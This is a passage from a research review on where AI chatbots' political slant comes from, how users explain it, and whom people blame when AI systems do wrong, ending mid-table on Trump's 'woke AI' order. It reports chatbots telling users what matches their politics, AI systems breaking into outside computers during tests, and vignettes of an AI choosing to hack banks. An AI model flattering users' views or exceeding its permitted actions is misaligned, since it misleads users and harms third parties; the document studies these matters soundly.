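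Several other results suggest that models' default positions are repeatable. Rewording the survey instructions changed relatively few answers. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in four-stage role-play conversations, and no model's overall score moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale. Post-training may contribute to this consistency. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after post-training and found that the post-trained version held the same beliefs more stably in 28 of 36 comparisons.

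Repeatable answers are weaker evidence of an opinion in a model than in a person. Aldahoul and colleagues use "ideology" to mean only a pattern of expressed positions, and note that models have no reputation or party loyalty to keep their views coherent. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found a left-libertarian lean mainly in larger models, but warns against treating it as proof that every model has a stable preference. The evidence best fits a default tendency that is fairly steady when users give no sign of their politics but shifts easily when they do.

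### Why data and design are hard to separate

There is no single correct way to divide a chatbot's slant between its training text and its raters. One reason is that the formula for reward training multiplies the odds from pretraining by a factor set by the reward model. If pretraining makes the warm answer on immigration three times as likely as the legalistic one, and the raters' preference multiplies those odds by 1.5, the chatbot will be 4.5 times as likely to give the warm answer as the legalistic one.

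Developers also choose the training text. Those who built TildeOpen, an open multilingual model, filtered out Russian state propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that Russian law suppresses dissent on some topics, such as LGBT rights, so Russian-language web pages disproportionately give the state's view. Filtering out the propaganda required a political judgement. A developer that left it in would also be making a choice, perhaps without noticing, and would probably get a model friendlier to the Kremlin.

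Leaving a known slant in place is also a decision, particularly if correcting it is cheap. Rozado made left-wing, right-wing and moderate versions of GPT-3.5 with modest amounts of extra training, using about 14,000 passages for the moderate one. A large company could easily afford this. So when a slant persists for years after researchers publicise it, the company has at least tolerated it, whatever caused it.

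The experiments by Graham and colleagues suggest that correcting a model's slant on one topic may shift its answers on others. Filtering the pretraining text might not help much, because Ceron and colleagues found that collections developers had filtered quite differently still leaned the same way politically. They don't recommend an equal split between left and right either, since a developer would still have to decide which opinions to include.

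Comparing companies from different countries doesn't isolate the source of the slant, because a developer's home country affects its training text, the languages its model supports and the rules it applies to answers all at once. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* gives the example of YandexGPT, which supports only Russian and English, and notes that outsiders can hardly separate these influences.

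### Which explanation fits which slant

The design explanation fits sudden or narrow slants best. Someone at xAI wrote the instruction behind Grok's "white genocide" replies, and Google admitted tuning Gemini to vary the people in its pictures. The explanation also fits Chinese chatbots' refusals to discuss sensitive subjects. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes these refusals from inherited bias because the government requires companies to restrict such content. The state is therefore as much the designer of these refusals as the companies are.

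For pro-government answers in particular languages, the data explanation has the strongest support, including an experiment that produced the effect.

The general left lean of American chatbots probably comes from their training text and from post-training choices that nobody made for political reasons. Rozado, whose quizzes did much to publicise the lean, warned that the results were not evidence of deliberate bias. Models from rival companies with very different owners share the lean, which would be surprising if each company had planned its own. The similarity could also arise because the companies share a political outlook or trained their models on one another's answers.

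None of the three explanations accounts well for answers that change with the user's politics. Chatbots probably give such answers because raters prefer responses that agree with them. A progressive and a conservative might each assume that the answers they get are the model's own view.

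## How do ordinary users explain what a chatbot says?

No published survey appears to have asked people whether a chatbot's political slant comes from its developer's wishes, its training text or an opinion of its own. Researchers have asked people how chatbots work, whether chatbots are neutral and how much they trust the companies behind them, but the answers are only indirect evidence of how people would explain a slant.

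*People's Perceptions Toward Bias and Related Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023), a review of the research, found little evidence on how people perceive bias in these models. Pollsters have since asked many questions about AI, but mostly about its effects. In two surveys in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 1,300 Americans how AI would affect 13 areas of life, from jobs to utility bills. Half expected it to make online news and information less accurate, but the center did not ask why a chatbot answers as it does.

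### The closest thing to a direct question

*AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), a study of gender bias, asked 100 students what contributes to bias in AI and let them choose several causes. Training data was the most common choice (74%), followed by algorithms (58%) and too little human oversight (56%), while 43% chose developer practices and 26% chose poor design. At least 17 students must have chosen both training data and developer practices, so some evidently don't see these as competing explanations.

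The students' answers suggest that they thought of bias mainly as an accident. 86% of them agreed that AI learns bias unintentionally, and the path model of blame treats insufficient oversight as a failure to prevent harm. "Developer practices" could mean either deliberate slanting or carelessness. None of the reported options attributed bias to an opinion held by the AI itself.

People may not explain political slant the way they explain gender bias. A company gains nothing obvious when its chatbot draws every surgeon as a man, but it is easy to see who benefits from a political slant. A student could reasonably blame old data for the male surgeons and OpenAI's politics for an answer about abortion.

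Interviews with people who had tried to provoke biased answers from chatbots gave a similar result. In *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (2024), all the interviewees named training data as a main cause of bias, and one worried about text from Reddit in particular. Some also blamed the systems' design. One of them mentioned "the biases of whatever company is producing the model", which could enter during fine-tuning. This is close to the design explanation, but people who talk about fine-tuning know more about language models than most users.

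Both ideas are older than ChatGPT. *Biased Programmers?* (2020) describes biased training data and biased programmers as the two prominent theories of algorithmic bias in both public debate and research. It also points out that programmers can pass on a bias unknowingly, so a survey would have to ask about intention separately.

### What people believe about how chatbots work

In August 2025, the policy organisation Searchlight Institute and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults. They published the full data, which the education researcher Punya Mishra analysed in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Most respondents knew what chatbots do (86% said that chatbots write and answer questions with text), but far fewer knew how chatbots do it.

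The table gives their answers to two questions, one on how AI learned to write and one on what it does when someone asks it something. Neither question mentioned political slant, so the right-hand column is inference.

| Belief | Share | How a believer might explain a slanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning:* it read huge amounts of text | 39% | Data explanation |
| *Learning:* programmers wrote rules for how to write | 33% | Design explanation |
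| *Learning:* people typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% | Design explanation, or the typists' own opinions |
| *Answering:* it looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Denial that there is a slant, or a one-sided database |
| *Answering:* it guesses the next words from learned patterns | 28% | Data explanation |
| *Answering:* it follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Design explanation |
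| *Answering:* a person in the background writes each answer | 6% | That person's opinions |

Users who believe a chatbot recites a script have the most direct reason to think its slant is there by design. If somebody wrote every sentence in advance, then somebody wrote the one-sided answer on immigration, and the company chose to use it. Users who believe a chatbot follows rules have less reason to think so, since a programmer could write a rule about tone or politeness without noticing that it favoured one side.

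The most popular belief, that the chatbot looks up an exact answer in a database, is the hardest to interpret. It implies that the chatbot has found a correct answer. Mishra worries that people who believe this will trust chatbots too much. On a political question, they might take a slanted answer for a fact. But if they already know the subject and disagree with the answer, they might suspect that someone filled the database with one side's material.

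Someone who believes that AI learned by reading would probably favour the data explanation. But people also get many of their opinions from reading, so the same belief fits the own-view explanation too. Searchlight offered no answer in which the AI forms opinions, so the survey can't show how many people think it does.

The answers to the two questions also conflict. Asked how chatbots learn, 56% chose an answer in which people supplied the rules or the responses, which would suggest that most Americans lean towards the design explanation. Asked how chatbots answer, only 27% chose an answer in which a person had written the words. Many respondents were probably guessing. Random guessing among four answers would give each 25%, and the 28% who chose word prediction is within the survey's margin of error of that.

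Some of the supposedly wrong beliefs are also partly right. Developers do train models on responses people have written, and someone who thought programmers write rules for chatbots would have been right about Grok's "white genocide" replies. Chatbots with web search do look things up. But someone who knows only that a model predicts words from its training text could easily overlook post-training and underestimate the developer's part in a slant.

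Older respondents were more likely to think that programmers wrote rules for the AI, while the youngest adults, college graduates and frequent users more often knew that it learned from text. If beliefs about learning shape explanations of slant, older people should blame developers more often, but nobody seems to have tested this. Experience made no difference when people were asked how chatbots produce answers. Among regular users, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose looking answers up in a database.

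A larger survey suggests that using AI makes people surer of their understanding without improving it much. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of 5,154 American adults surveyed in July and August 2026 said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average, about what they would have scored by tossing a coin. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was only 49%.

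Party loyalty may matter more than technical knowledge. The Rutgers researchers found that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Changes in technical knowledge would hardly move the two parties in opposite directions. Political events are a more likely cause, and they could similarly change how people explain slant.

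### A library without opinions

Interviews show how people reason when nobody gives them a list of answers. *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews that the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, conducted in October 2025 with 27 people in the United States and 26 in India. All of them used a chatbot at least once a week and followed the news. They shared their screens and talked through what they were doing. The interviewers did not estimate how common each view was, because such a group doesn't represent the public.

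One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library" of information that humans had stored. This view resembles the database belief in the Searchlight survey, and it seems to have led people to trust chatbots. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports that many of the Indian interviewees saw chatbots as neutral aggregators and used them to escape bias in the mainstream media. They didn't fully recognise that the models had learned largely from those same media. Several Americans also thought chatbots were unbiased because they drew on news sources with different points of view.

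Only one interviewee, an American, raised anything like the problem of who selects a chatbot's sources, wondering what percentage of an answer came from each one. If the chatbot was relying 70% on Fox News and 30% on CNN, this person wanted it to aim for an even split next time. Like the data explanation, this worry was about the balance of sources, but it concerned the articles a chatbot consults rather than its training text. The proposed remedy would also work only if the chatbot could change the balance when asked.

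Another American said that chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so can't give biased information. This assumes that bias can only come from a chatbot's own opinions. A newspaper archive has no opinions either, but a reader who relied on it would still absorb the newspaper's slant. For people who reason this way, learning that a chatbot is only a machine could make a slant harder to notice.

At least one interviewee suspected the developer, calling chatbots a "black box" and fearing that they might promote particular products without disclosing a financial interest. That is a design explanation with a commercial motive. People who suspect hidden advertising might easily come to suspect hidden political slant, but CNTI reports only the commercial worry.

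Others had no explanation. One asked, "Where does it get the information?" and said they didn't know. A survey that made such people choose among the three explanations would record opinions they had formed on the spot.

### Does "thinking" imply a political view?

Many of CNTI's interviewees talked about what chatbots "know", "understand" or "think". Some were clearly using these words as shorthand, but others seemed confused by them and assumed, for example, that a chatbot had read and understood the articles it cited. CNTI doesn't report that anyone attributed political convictions to a chatbot. The person who said that chatbots have no opinion may well have used the same words, so such language is poor evidence that people think a chatbot expresses its own views.

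One Indian interviewee liked to argue with chatbots and challenge their "opinion" on topics like job automation, to see how they would defend it. Another held a full debate about whether Messi or Ronaldo was the better footballer, after telling the chatbot to be blunt and unbiased. A person can enjoy this without believing that the chatbot cares about football. Telling it to be unbiased also suggests that the user thought they could adjust its stance.

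People seem to view chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them, according to 2025 research cited in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026). This counts against the idea that most users start with the own-view explanation. It may also count against the design explanation, at least until a news story or a politician reminds people that a company with its own interests made the chatbot.

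Some people go further and credit chatbots with an inner life. In *How the World Lives with AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that surveys people around the world about AI, reports that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious. But something can be conscious without having political views, as a dog is, and a user could think that Grok has consistent political views without believing that it feels anything. These answers therefore show only that many people would not dismiss as absurd the explanation that a chatbot is expressing its own views.

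*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study where folk theories about chatbots come from. Folk theories are ordinary people's informal accounts of how a technology works. Participants built theirs by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects.

Each of these habits could affect how someone explains a slant, though the focus groups did not establish this. The phrase "machine learning" might suggest a machine that learns on its own, without a developer. A person whose chatbot usually agrees with them would have no reason to look for a slant. The choice of comparison also matters, because a library suggests stored facts while a newspaper suggests an owner.

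Li and colleagues also found that folk theories shape how people deal with chatbots. CNTI's interviews seem to include examples. Some interviewees told the chatbot to use only "verified" or "evidence-based" references, which makes sense if they think of it as a library with some bad books. People who think it has a position to defend would have more reason to argue with it. Researchers might therefore learn something about how people explain a chatbot's answers by watching what they do after one they consider slanted.

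CNTI's interviewees were also much more forgiving of chatbots than of journalists. They gently corrected a chatbot's wrong answers and carried on, but were suspicious of bias and commercial interests in the news. If they treated political slant the same way, they would see it as a mistake to correct rather than a sign of anyone's intentions. But errors about football schedules aren't political, and people may be less patient when an answer offends them.

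### When users go looking for bias

CNTI's interviewees mostly checked an answer when it contradicted what they already believed or when a mistake would have serious consequences. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead asked 254 people in the United States to look for problems. Over 551 conversations, participants could talk to a chatbot about anything and flag responses they thought were problematic, questionable or unfair.

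Many users failed to find the problems they expected. Users' trust in the chatbot rose whether or not they had found something wrong. Those who trusted it more at the start were also less likely to flag anything.

According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, participants often looked for obvious problems such as political favouritism, and many took the lack of a glaring fault as evidence that the chatbot was reliable. This is a poor test for slant because a person in an ordinary conversation, unlike Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's respondents, has no second answer to compare with the first.

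Tolsdorf and colleagues think trust rose partly because users tend to treat a chatbot's outputs as deliberate and reasoned rather than as products of probability. Users who see a slanted answer as deliberate might take it for the model's considered opinion or the company's policy. They might also just think it is correct, and since trust rose, that may have been the most common reaction in this study. But the trust ratings don't show whom participants would have held responsible for a slant.

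According to the university's account, people who have found a chatbot helpful are also likely to trust their own impression over an outside warning that it is biased. Published measurements of slant may therefore do little to persuade regular users that chatbots are slanted.

### Trusting the chatbot but not its maker

The design explanation should appeal to the many people who distrust technology companies. In Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025), which polled 1,519 American adults in September 2025, 27% agreed that they trusted tech companies to develop AI responsibly and 46% disagreed. A company can be irresponsible without being partisan, so this distrust is at least as consistent with suspecting negligence as with suspecting a political plan.

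Distrust of AI companies doesn't seem to extend fully to their chatbots. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports three rounds of surveys in 2025, each with about 1,000 people from around the world. Respondents tended to trust AI chatbots to act in their best interests but did not trust AI companies to do what is right.

If people generally believed that a chatbot carried out its developer's wishes, they should have distrusted both. Perhaps they see the chatbot as separate from the company, and so might not blame the company for a slant. Or perhaps they judge the chatbot by their own experience and the company by the news, without connecting the two. The second explanation seems more likely to me, and it would mean that people could quickly connect the two after a well-publicised scandal.

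People may also find it easier to imagine a motive for some companies than for others. For *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people about how chatbots work with other apps and services. The interviewees trusted the way ChatGPT works with other services more than the way Google's Gemini does, and had a simpler and more consistent idea of how it worked. Google already runs many people's email and search, which may give users more reason to be suspicious. But blind raters saw far more political slant in OpenAI's answers than in Google's, so suspicion of a company may be a bad guide to the slant of its chatbot.

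### Is generative AI a neutral tool?

In June 2025, Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* came close to asking about slant in general. It asked 1,000 American adults whether they would describe generative AI, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, as a "neutral" tool. 39% said no, 35% said yes and 26% were unsure. The margin of error was 3.8 points, so the poll doesn't establish that more Americans reject that description than accept it.

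To say no, respondents had to agree that generative AI "comes with a set of assumptions" however people use it. The wording doesn't specify where the assumptions come from. Respondents would choose this answer whether they thought OpenAI had told ChatGPT to favour Democrats, it had picked up a lean from newspapers, or it had worked out its own politics. The same answer would also fit someone who was thinking of assumptions about women or life outside America rather than political slant.

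The "yes" answer has a different problem, because it combined two claims, that the tool is neutral and that everything depends on how people use it. Someone who has noticed that chatbots agree with whoever is talking to them might choose it without necessarily thinking the answers are neutral. That observation is reasonable, because models' answers shift considerably when a user states a party affiliation. Someone who believes both that the tool has built-in assumptions and that its use matters had no suitable answer.

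A better survey could show respondents an actual answer they consider slanted, then ask separately whether the company wanted the slant, whether the company knew about it, whether it came from the training text and whether the AI has political opinions. Respondents could say yes to more than one question, as the students did, or say they don't know.

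## Whom do people blame when an AI system does wrong?

When an AI system does wrong, people mostly blame the company behind it, according to polls and experiments on break-ins, wrong advice and unfair decisions. Many also blame the AI itself, but usually alongside a company. None of these studies appears to cover who is at fault for a chatbot's political slant, so applying their findings to slant is an inference.

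### Polls that ask for one culprit

In 2026, after reports that AI systems had broken into outside organisations' computers during tests, YouGov asked the British public who bore the most responsibility for such incidents. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system, and 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers. Government or regulators were chosen by 8%, the organisation whose computers the AI had entered by 7%, and 14% didn't know. People over 65 were somewhat more likely than others to blame the researchers (21%), but every age group put the company first. Nearly two-thirds of the public wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes.

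An earlier YouGov poll, from 2024, was about customer service chatbots. An airline's chatbot had promised a discount to a passenger booking a flight for a family emergency, and the passenger later learned that the discount wasn't available. YouGov asked over 18,000 people in 17 markets who was most to blame when a chatbot gives wrong information. Most (54%) chose the company using the chatbot, while 26% chose its developer, 3% chose the customers and 3% blamed no one.

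People therefore seem to first blame whoever offers the system to the public. The companies that offer ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok also developed them, so there is little need to distinguish provider from developer. But a newspaper that built an assistant on OpenAI's model might take most of the blame for a slant that came from OpenAI's training.

In the same poll, 71% thought companies should generally be responsible for wrong information from their chatbots, slightly fewer than the 76% who said so for mistakes by customer service staff and the 79% for errors on a website. The chatbot figure ranged from 57% in France to 81% in Britain.

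Neither poll's published results include an answer that blames the AI. Letting people choose only one answer also hides shared blame. If everyone in a poll thought a company deserved 60% of the blame and its AI 40%, they would all choose the company, and the results would show no blame for the AI. Likewise, the 26% who chose the developer in the 2024 poll are the people who blamed it more than anyone or anything else, and many of the others may have blamed it too.

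### Does blaming the AI excuse the developer?

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had British and American participants read about a user, an AI system and a theft from bank accounts. Participants then separately rated each party from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how much it caused the losses and how much blame it deserved.

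One experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| What happened | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack banks | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

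Participants shifted blame to the AI when it chose the method, but did not blame it more when it also chose the goal. They blamed humans more than AIs for the same decision. A human who decided to hack banks after an AI asked for money received an average blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision after a human asked.

Carro and Lagnado then added the developer to the story. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had never run the tests. Participants rated the developer's causal role at around 80 in both versions. Ratings of the user fell when the developer was added, but ratings of the AI hardly changed. Where the AI had chosen to hack, participants still rated its causal role at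 73, not reliably different from the developer's, so they evidently saw both as major causes.

A company that knowingly releases a slanted chatbot seems worse than one that never checked. The experiment might suggest that the public would treat them alike, but the developer that knew about the danger appeared alongside a user who wanted to rob banks, and this user may have drawn blame away from the developer. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary only what the developer knew.

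It is also unclear which row of the table a political answer resembles. When a user asks whether the government should deport more people, the user chooses the topic and the model produces the arguments, which seems to match the second row. But a reader who thinks the chatbot recites a script would not think the AI had decided anything.

### Where the blame goes when the AI can't take it

In the mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, participants divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI system, and the business that deployed it. Each participant judged two cases, and 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one.

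The jurors blamed the AI more often in the cases where the deployer had contributed to the harm. Nearly 40% gave it some fault for leaking a manuscript, but under 10% did so in a case about a weight-loss plan, in which the researchers had given the deployer no part in causing the harm. If people blamed an AI only because they had no company to blame, the pattern should have been the reverse. Some jurors apparently saw a connection between the AI's failure and the company's. One gave the AI a smaller share of the fault for repeating confidential material because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that".

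The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In the manuscript case, three jurors had started with the same division: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They reassigned the AI's 15% quite differently:

- One gave all of it to the deployer, whose share rose to 55%.
- Another spread it in proportion, ending with 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user.
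- The third cut the deployer's share to 30%, and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

Many jurors used the second juror's method, so the result depends on how much of the AI's blame one expects the deployer to absorb. In 71 of the 97 cases where a juror had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the victim or user rather than the deployer. If dividing that share proportionally counts as neutral, the victim or user took on more than a proportional share in only 26 of 95 cases.

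Someone convinced that a chatbot can't have opinions may therefore still not blame its developer for a slant. They could instead blame the user for asking a leading question. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) often criticised the human in a story about an AI's misconduct, for instance for giving unclear instructions or not switching to another model. More experienced users frequently pointed to poor prompting. Others, including people who didn't use AI, blamed the programmer as the cause of anything the technology does.

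### Seeing a mind in the machine

Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for how much mental capacity people see in something. They distinguish agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to sense and feel. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) cites research in which people saw moderate agency and little experience in AI systems. According to research summarised in *Features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences*, seeing agency in something goes mainly with holding it responsible, while seeing experience goes mainly with wanting to protect it from harm. For example, people know that a newborn baby feels pain, but they don't blame it for crying.

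To attribute slant to a chatbot's own views, people seem to need to see it as having agency more than experience. A reader who dislikes a view they think is Grok's own could blame Grok and blame xAI less, or blame Grok without blaming xAI any less.

Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested both possibilities in three studies. In the first, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, one of which involved an AI censoring important news. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each point higher that people rated how much of a mind the AI had, on a seven-point scale, they assigned about four percentage points more of the responsibility to the AI and about three points less to the company.

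The second study varied how human the AI seemed. Some of the 163 participants read about a plain computer program, while others read about "Tay", described as a tall 30-year-old man with a dog and a favourite film. Participants rated each party's fault separately, so blaming one party more didn't require blaming another less. They blamed Tay more than the plain program, but didn't blame the company, the programmer or the government any less.

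In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Joo returned to measuring blame in percentages, and the company's share again fell when the AI had a name and played the guitar. The result only just reached statistical significance, on a test for a change in one direction.

The answer format mattered, possibly because percentage shares of blame must add up to 100. Someone who rates a company's fault at 8 out of 10 and its AI's at 0 would give the company 100% of the blame. If a description of the AI as a guitar player leads that person to rate its fault at 4, the company's share drops to 67%, although their opinion of the company hasn't changed. The second study therefore gives some reason to think that people who see a mind in an AI blame it more without blaming the company less. That study was fairly small, and because of a technical problem,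 many participants saw only one story instead of two. In all three studies, participants blamed the company more than the AI, however human the AI seemed.

People sometimes divide responsibility even when nothing requires it. Carro and Lagnado used a separate scale for each party, so rating one higher did not require rating another lower. But when they split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the user's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, even though the user did exactly the same thing in both stories.

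Researchers have long found a link between seeing a mind in something and blaming it, but its strength varies. *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) used seven AI failures from the news, including a beauty contest whose AI judge chose mostly light-skinned winners. People who saw more mind in the AI saw its actions as more intentional and more wrong. Among the mock jurors, by contrast, seeing agency or experience in the AI systems they used every day had almost no connection with how much fault they assigned to the AI in the case. Perhaps people's opinions of their own chatbot are a poor guide to how they will judge a different system that has deleted somebody's files.

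Shank and DeSanti also found that when an AI did something wrong, participants judged the AI more harshly, but not the organisation, the programmer or the users. This may not contradict the polls, because participants could have blamed the organisation even if the wrongdoing didn't make them judge it more harshly.

### Calling the AI an agent

Wording can affect how people divide responsibility. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students one of two accounts of "Dr. A.I.", a model that recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. In one account, Dr. A.I. "made an error", and in the other it was a tool, designed by a company, that generated a recommendation. Students with little experience of AI held Dr. A.I. more responsible when the account described it as an agent, but experienced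 students did not.

Petersen and Almor also report that this wording reduced the responsibility assigned to the company, but the evidence for that is weak. The company's average rating was slightly higher in the agent version (72 out of 100, against 69), and the reduction appeared only in a statistical model that accounted for students' experience.

Headlines that present a chatbot's output as its own opinion might therefore lead newer users to blame the chatbot more, without much change in how much they blame its developer. Something similar may happen with credit. In an experiment reported in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, people gave an AI more responsibility for a picture when the description presented the AI as an artist instead of an artist's tool.

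Across both versions of the Dr. A.I. story, the students rated the company's responsibility at about 70 on average, the AI's at 49 and the patients' at just over 40. They disagreed sharply about the AI, with 16 students giving it no responsibility and 11 giving it the maximum. Participants in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) disagreed similarly when they explained their ratings. Some wrote that the AI had made the judgement, and others that "blame cannot be assigned to software". Participants blamed developers according to how much control they thought developers had over the AI's decision.

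### Do people forgive an algorithm more easily?

Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, took wrongs that people had reported AI systems committing and wrote nearly identical stories about humans. Participants judged the humans as more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy, often explaining that the AI was programmed and so hadn't meant it. People who reason this way could still blame the programmer, whose intentions are central to the design explanation of slant.

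Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* that people are also less angry when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does. In one of their eight studies, 770 people read that a technology company hired almost no women because the first stage of screening gave women low ratings. Participants' outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when a human had done the screening and 61 when an algorithm had. They thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, and this belief statistically accounted for the difference. In another study, 225 men rated the company's liability for intentional discrimination at an average of 67 when a human had done the screening and 49 when an algorithm had.

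Outrage returned when people learned something bad about the algorithm's makers. Nearly 800 participants read about discrimination at Amazon and rated their outrage from 1 to 7.

| Who discriminated | Average outrage |
|---|---|
| A human recruiter | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from a firm known for treating women badly | 5.83 |
| An algorithm, with nothing about its makers | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from a firm known for treating women well | 4.96 |

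The algorithm did the same thing in every version of the experiment. The experiment is probably the best support for the idea that a right-wing answer from Grok angers people more because of what they know about Elon Musk. The same effect would benefit OpenAI or Google among people who think their staff are politically balanced. But Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that the sexist firm may simply have annoyed participants, whatever they thought of its algorithm.

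It is less certain whether using an algorithm protects an organisation from blame. Bigman and colleagues found that people were more annoyed with a company that used an algorithm for hiring than with one that used a human, even before they heard about any discrimination. After they heard about it, average outrage was 65 at the company that used an algorithm and 60 at the one that used a human, a difference that could have been due to chance.

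Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, reported in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*. Participants held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human. They held an organisation more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside supplier had. The major chatbot companies train their own models, so this evidence suggests they should not expect much leniency.

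In another study by Bigman and colleagues, 155 Norwegian technology workers were less outraged at an algorithm than at a human. The gap was widest among those who claimed the most knowledge of AI, perhaps because they thought of skewed data first. *For Me or Against Me?* found that people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and reacted less negatively, when it came from an AI rather than a human. A conservative might similarly give a left-leaning chatbot more benefit of the doubt than a left-leaning columnist, but participants in that study weren't judging political answers.

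### What is different about a political slant

People agree that emptying strangers' bank accounts is wrong, but they disagree about whether a particular chatbot is slanted. Even when the AI in Shank and DeSanti's stories did something wrong, only 43.5% of participants were sure that a moral violation had occurred. Agreement about a contested answer on immigration would probably be even lower and vary by party. A poll on blame for slant would therefore have to distinguish people who see slant but don't blame the developer from people who see no slant.

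Readers who welcome a chatbot's slant may give the company less credit for it than if people had chosen it. Bigman and colleagues also described companies that hired unusually many women. Participants' approval averaged 51 out of 100 when a human recruiter was responsible and 42 when an algorithm was. Similarly, a Democrat pleased by ChatGPT's answers might be less grateful to OpenAI than to a newspaper whose editors had chosen the same slant.

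The bank story also differs from political slant in motive. The developer in the story did not want anyone robbed, so participants were judging its carelessness, whereas a developer might want its chatbot to have a political slant. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much people would blame a company whose owner's politics match the slant, and they are of little use for predicting how much people would blame a company with no known politics.

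In the study closest to political slant, a small one called *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 34 people compared manipulative chatbot answers with neutral ones in eleven scenarios. Biased framing was one of the cues that led participants to notice manipulation. They held companies and developers, the model itself, or users responsible, and often described responsibility as shared or unclear. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, participants also distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company. One apology attributed a biased answer to biased training data. The researchers wondered how people would have reacted if it had blamed the company instead, but they didn't test this.

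Bigman and colleagues came closest to asking about the three explanations of slant, but their study was about hiring. In a short additional study, 183 people read about an algorithm that discriminated against women. They rated how far it was trained to copy earlier decisions, to follow its programmers' views and beliefs, and to make independent decisions. These statements roughly match the data, design and own-view explanations, though the second leaves out intention. Participants agreed with all three to a similar degree. If they had been allowed only one answer, one explanation could have been chosen far more often than the others, even if most participants only slightly preferred it.

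## What have politicians, campaigners and companies told the public?

Few people have first-hand knowledge of AI companies, so the public hears most explanations of slant from people with a stake in the answer. Donald Trump and many conservative campaigners say that developers built slant in. Other critics blame the training text or don't give a cause. Companies mostly promise balance and report progress towards it, without explaining where the remaining slant comes from.

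### The executive order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that limits which language models federal agencies may buy. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The order uses more sober language but starts from the same explanation. It warns of ideological biases and social agendas "built into AI models". Its first example is plainly the pictures Gemini produced in 2024, though it doesn't name Google. The order attributes those pictures to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. Google had admitted tuning Gemini to show a variety of people but said it had not wanted the inaccurate pictures.

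Under the order, agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan and not to "manipulate responses" to favour an ideological dogma (the order's example is DEI). Under the same principle, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

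The word "intentionally" makes this ban much narrower than Trump's speech. The table shows how the ban would apply if a federal employee got the one-sided answer on deportation from the earlier example, for each of the four ways that answer could have come about.

| Cause of the one-sided answer | Did the developer intentionally encode it? |
|---|---|
| A manager added a hidden instruction to the system prompt | Yes |
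| Raters preferred such answers, and the company noticed the lean but released the model | Arguable, since it accepted the lean without setting out to create it |
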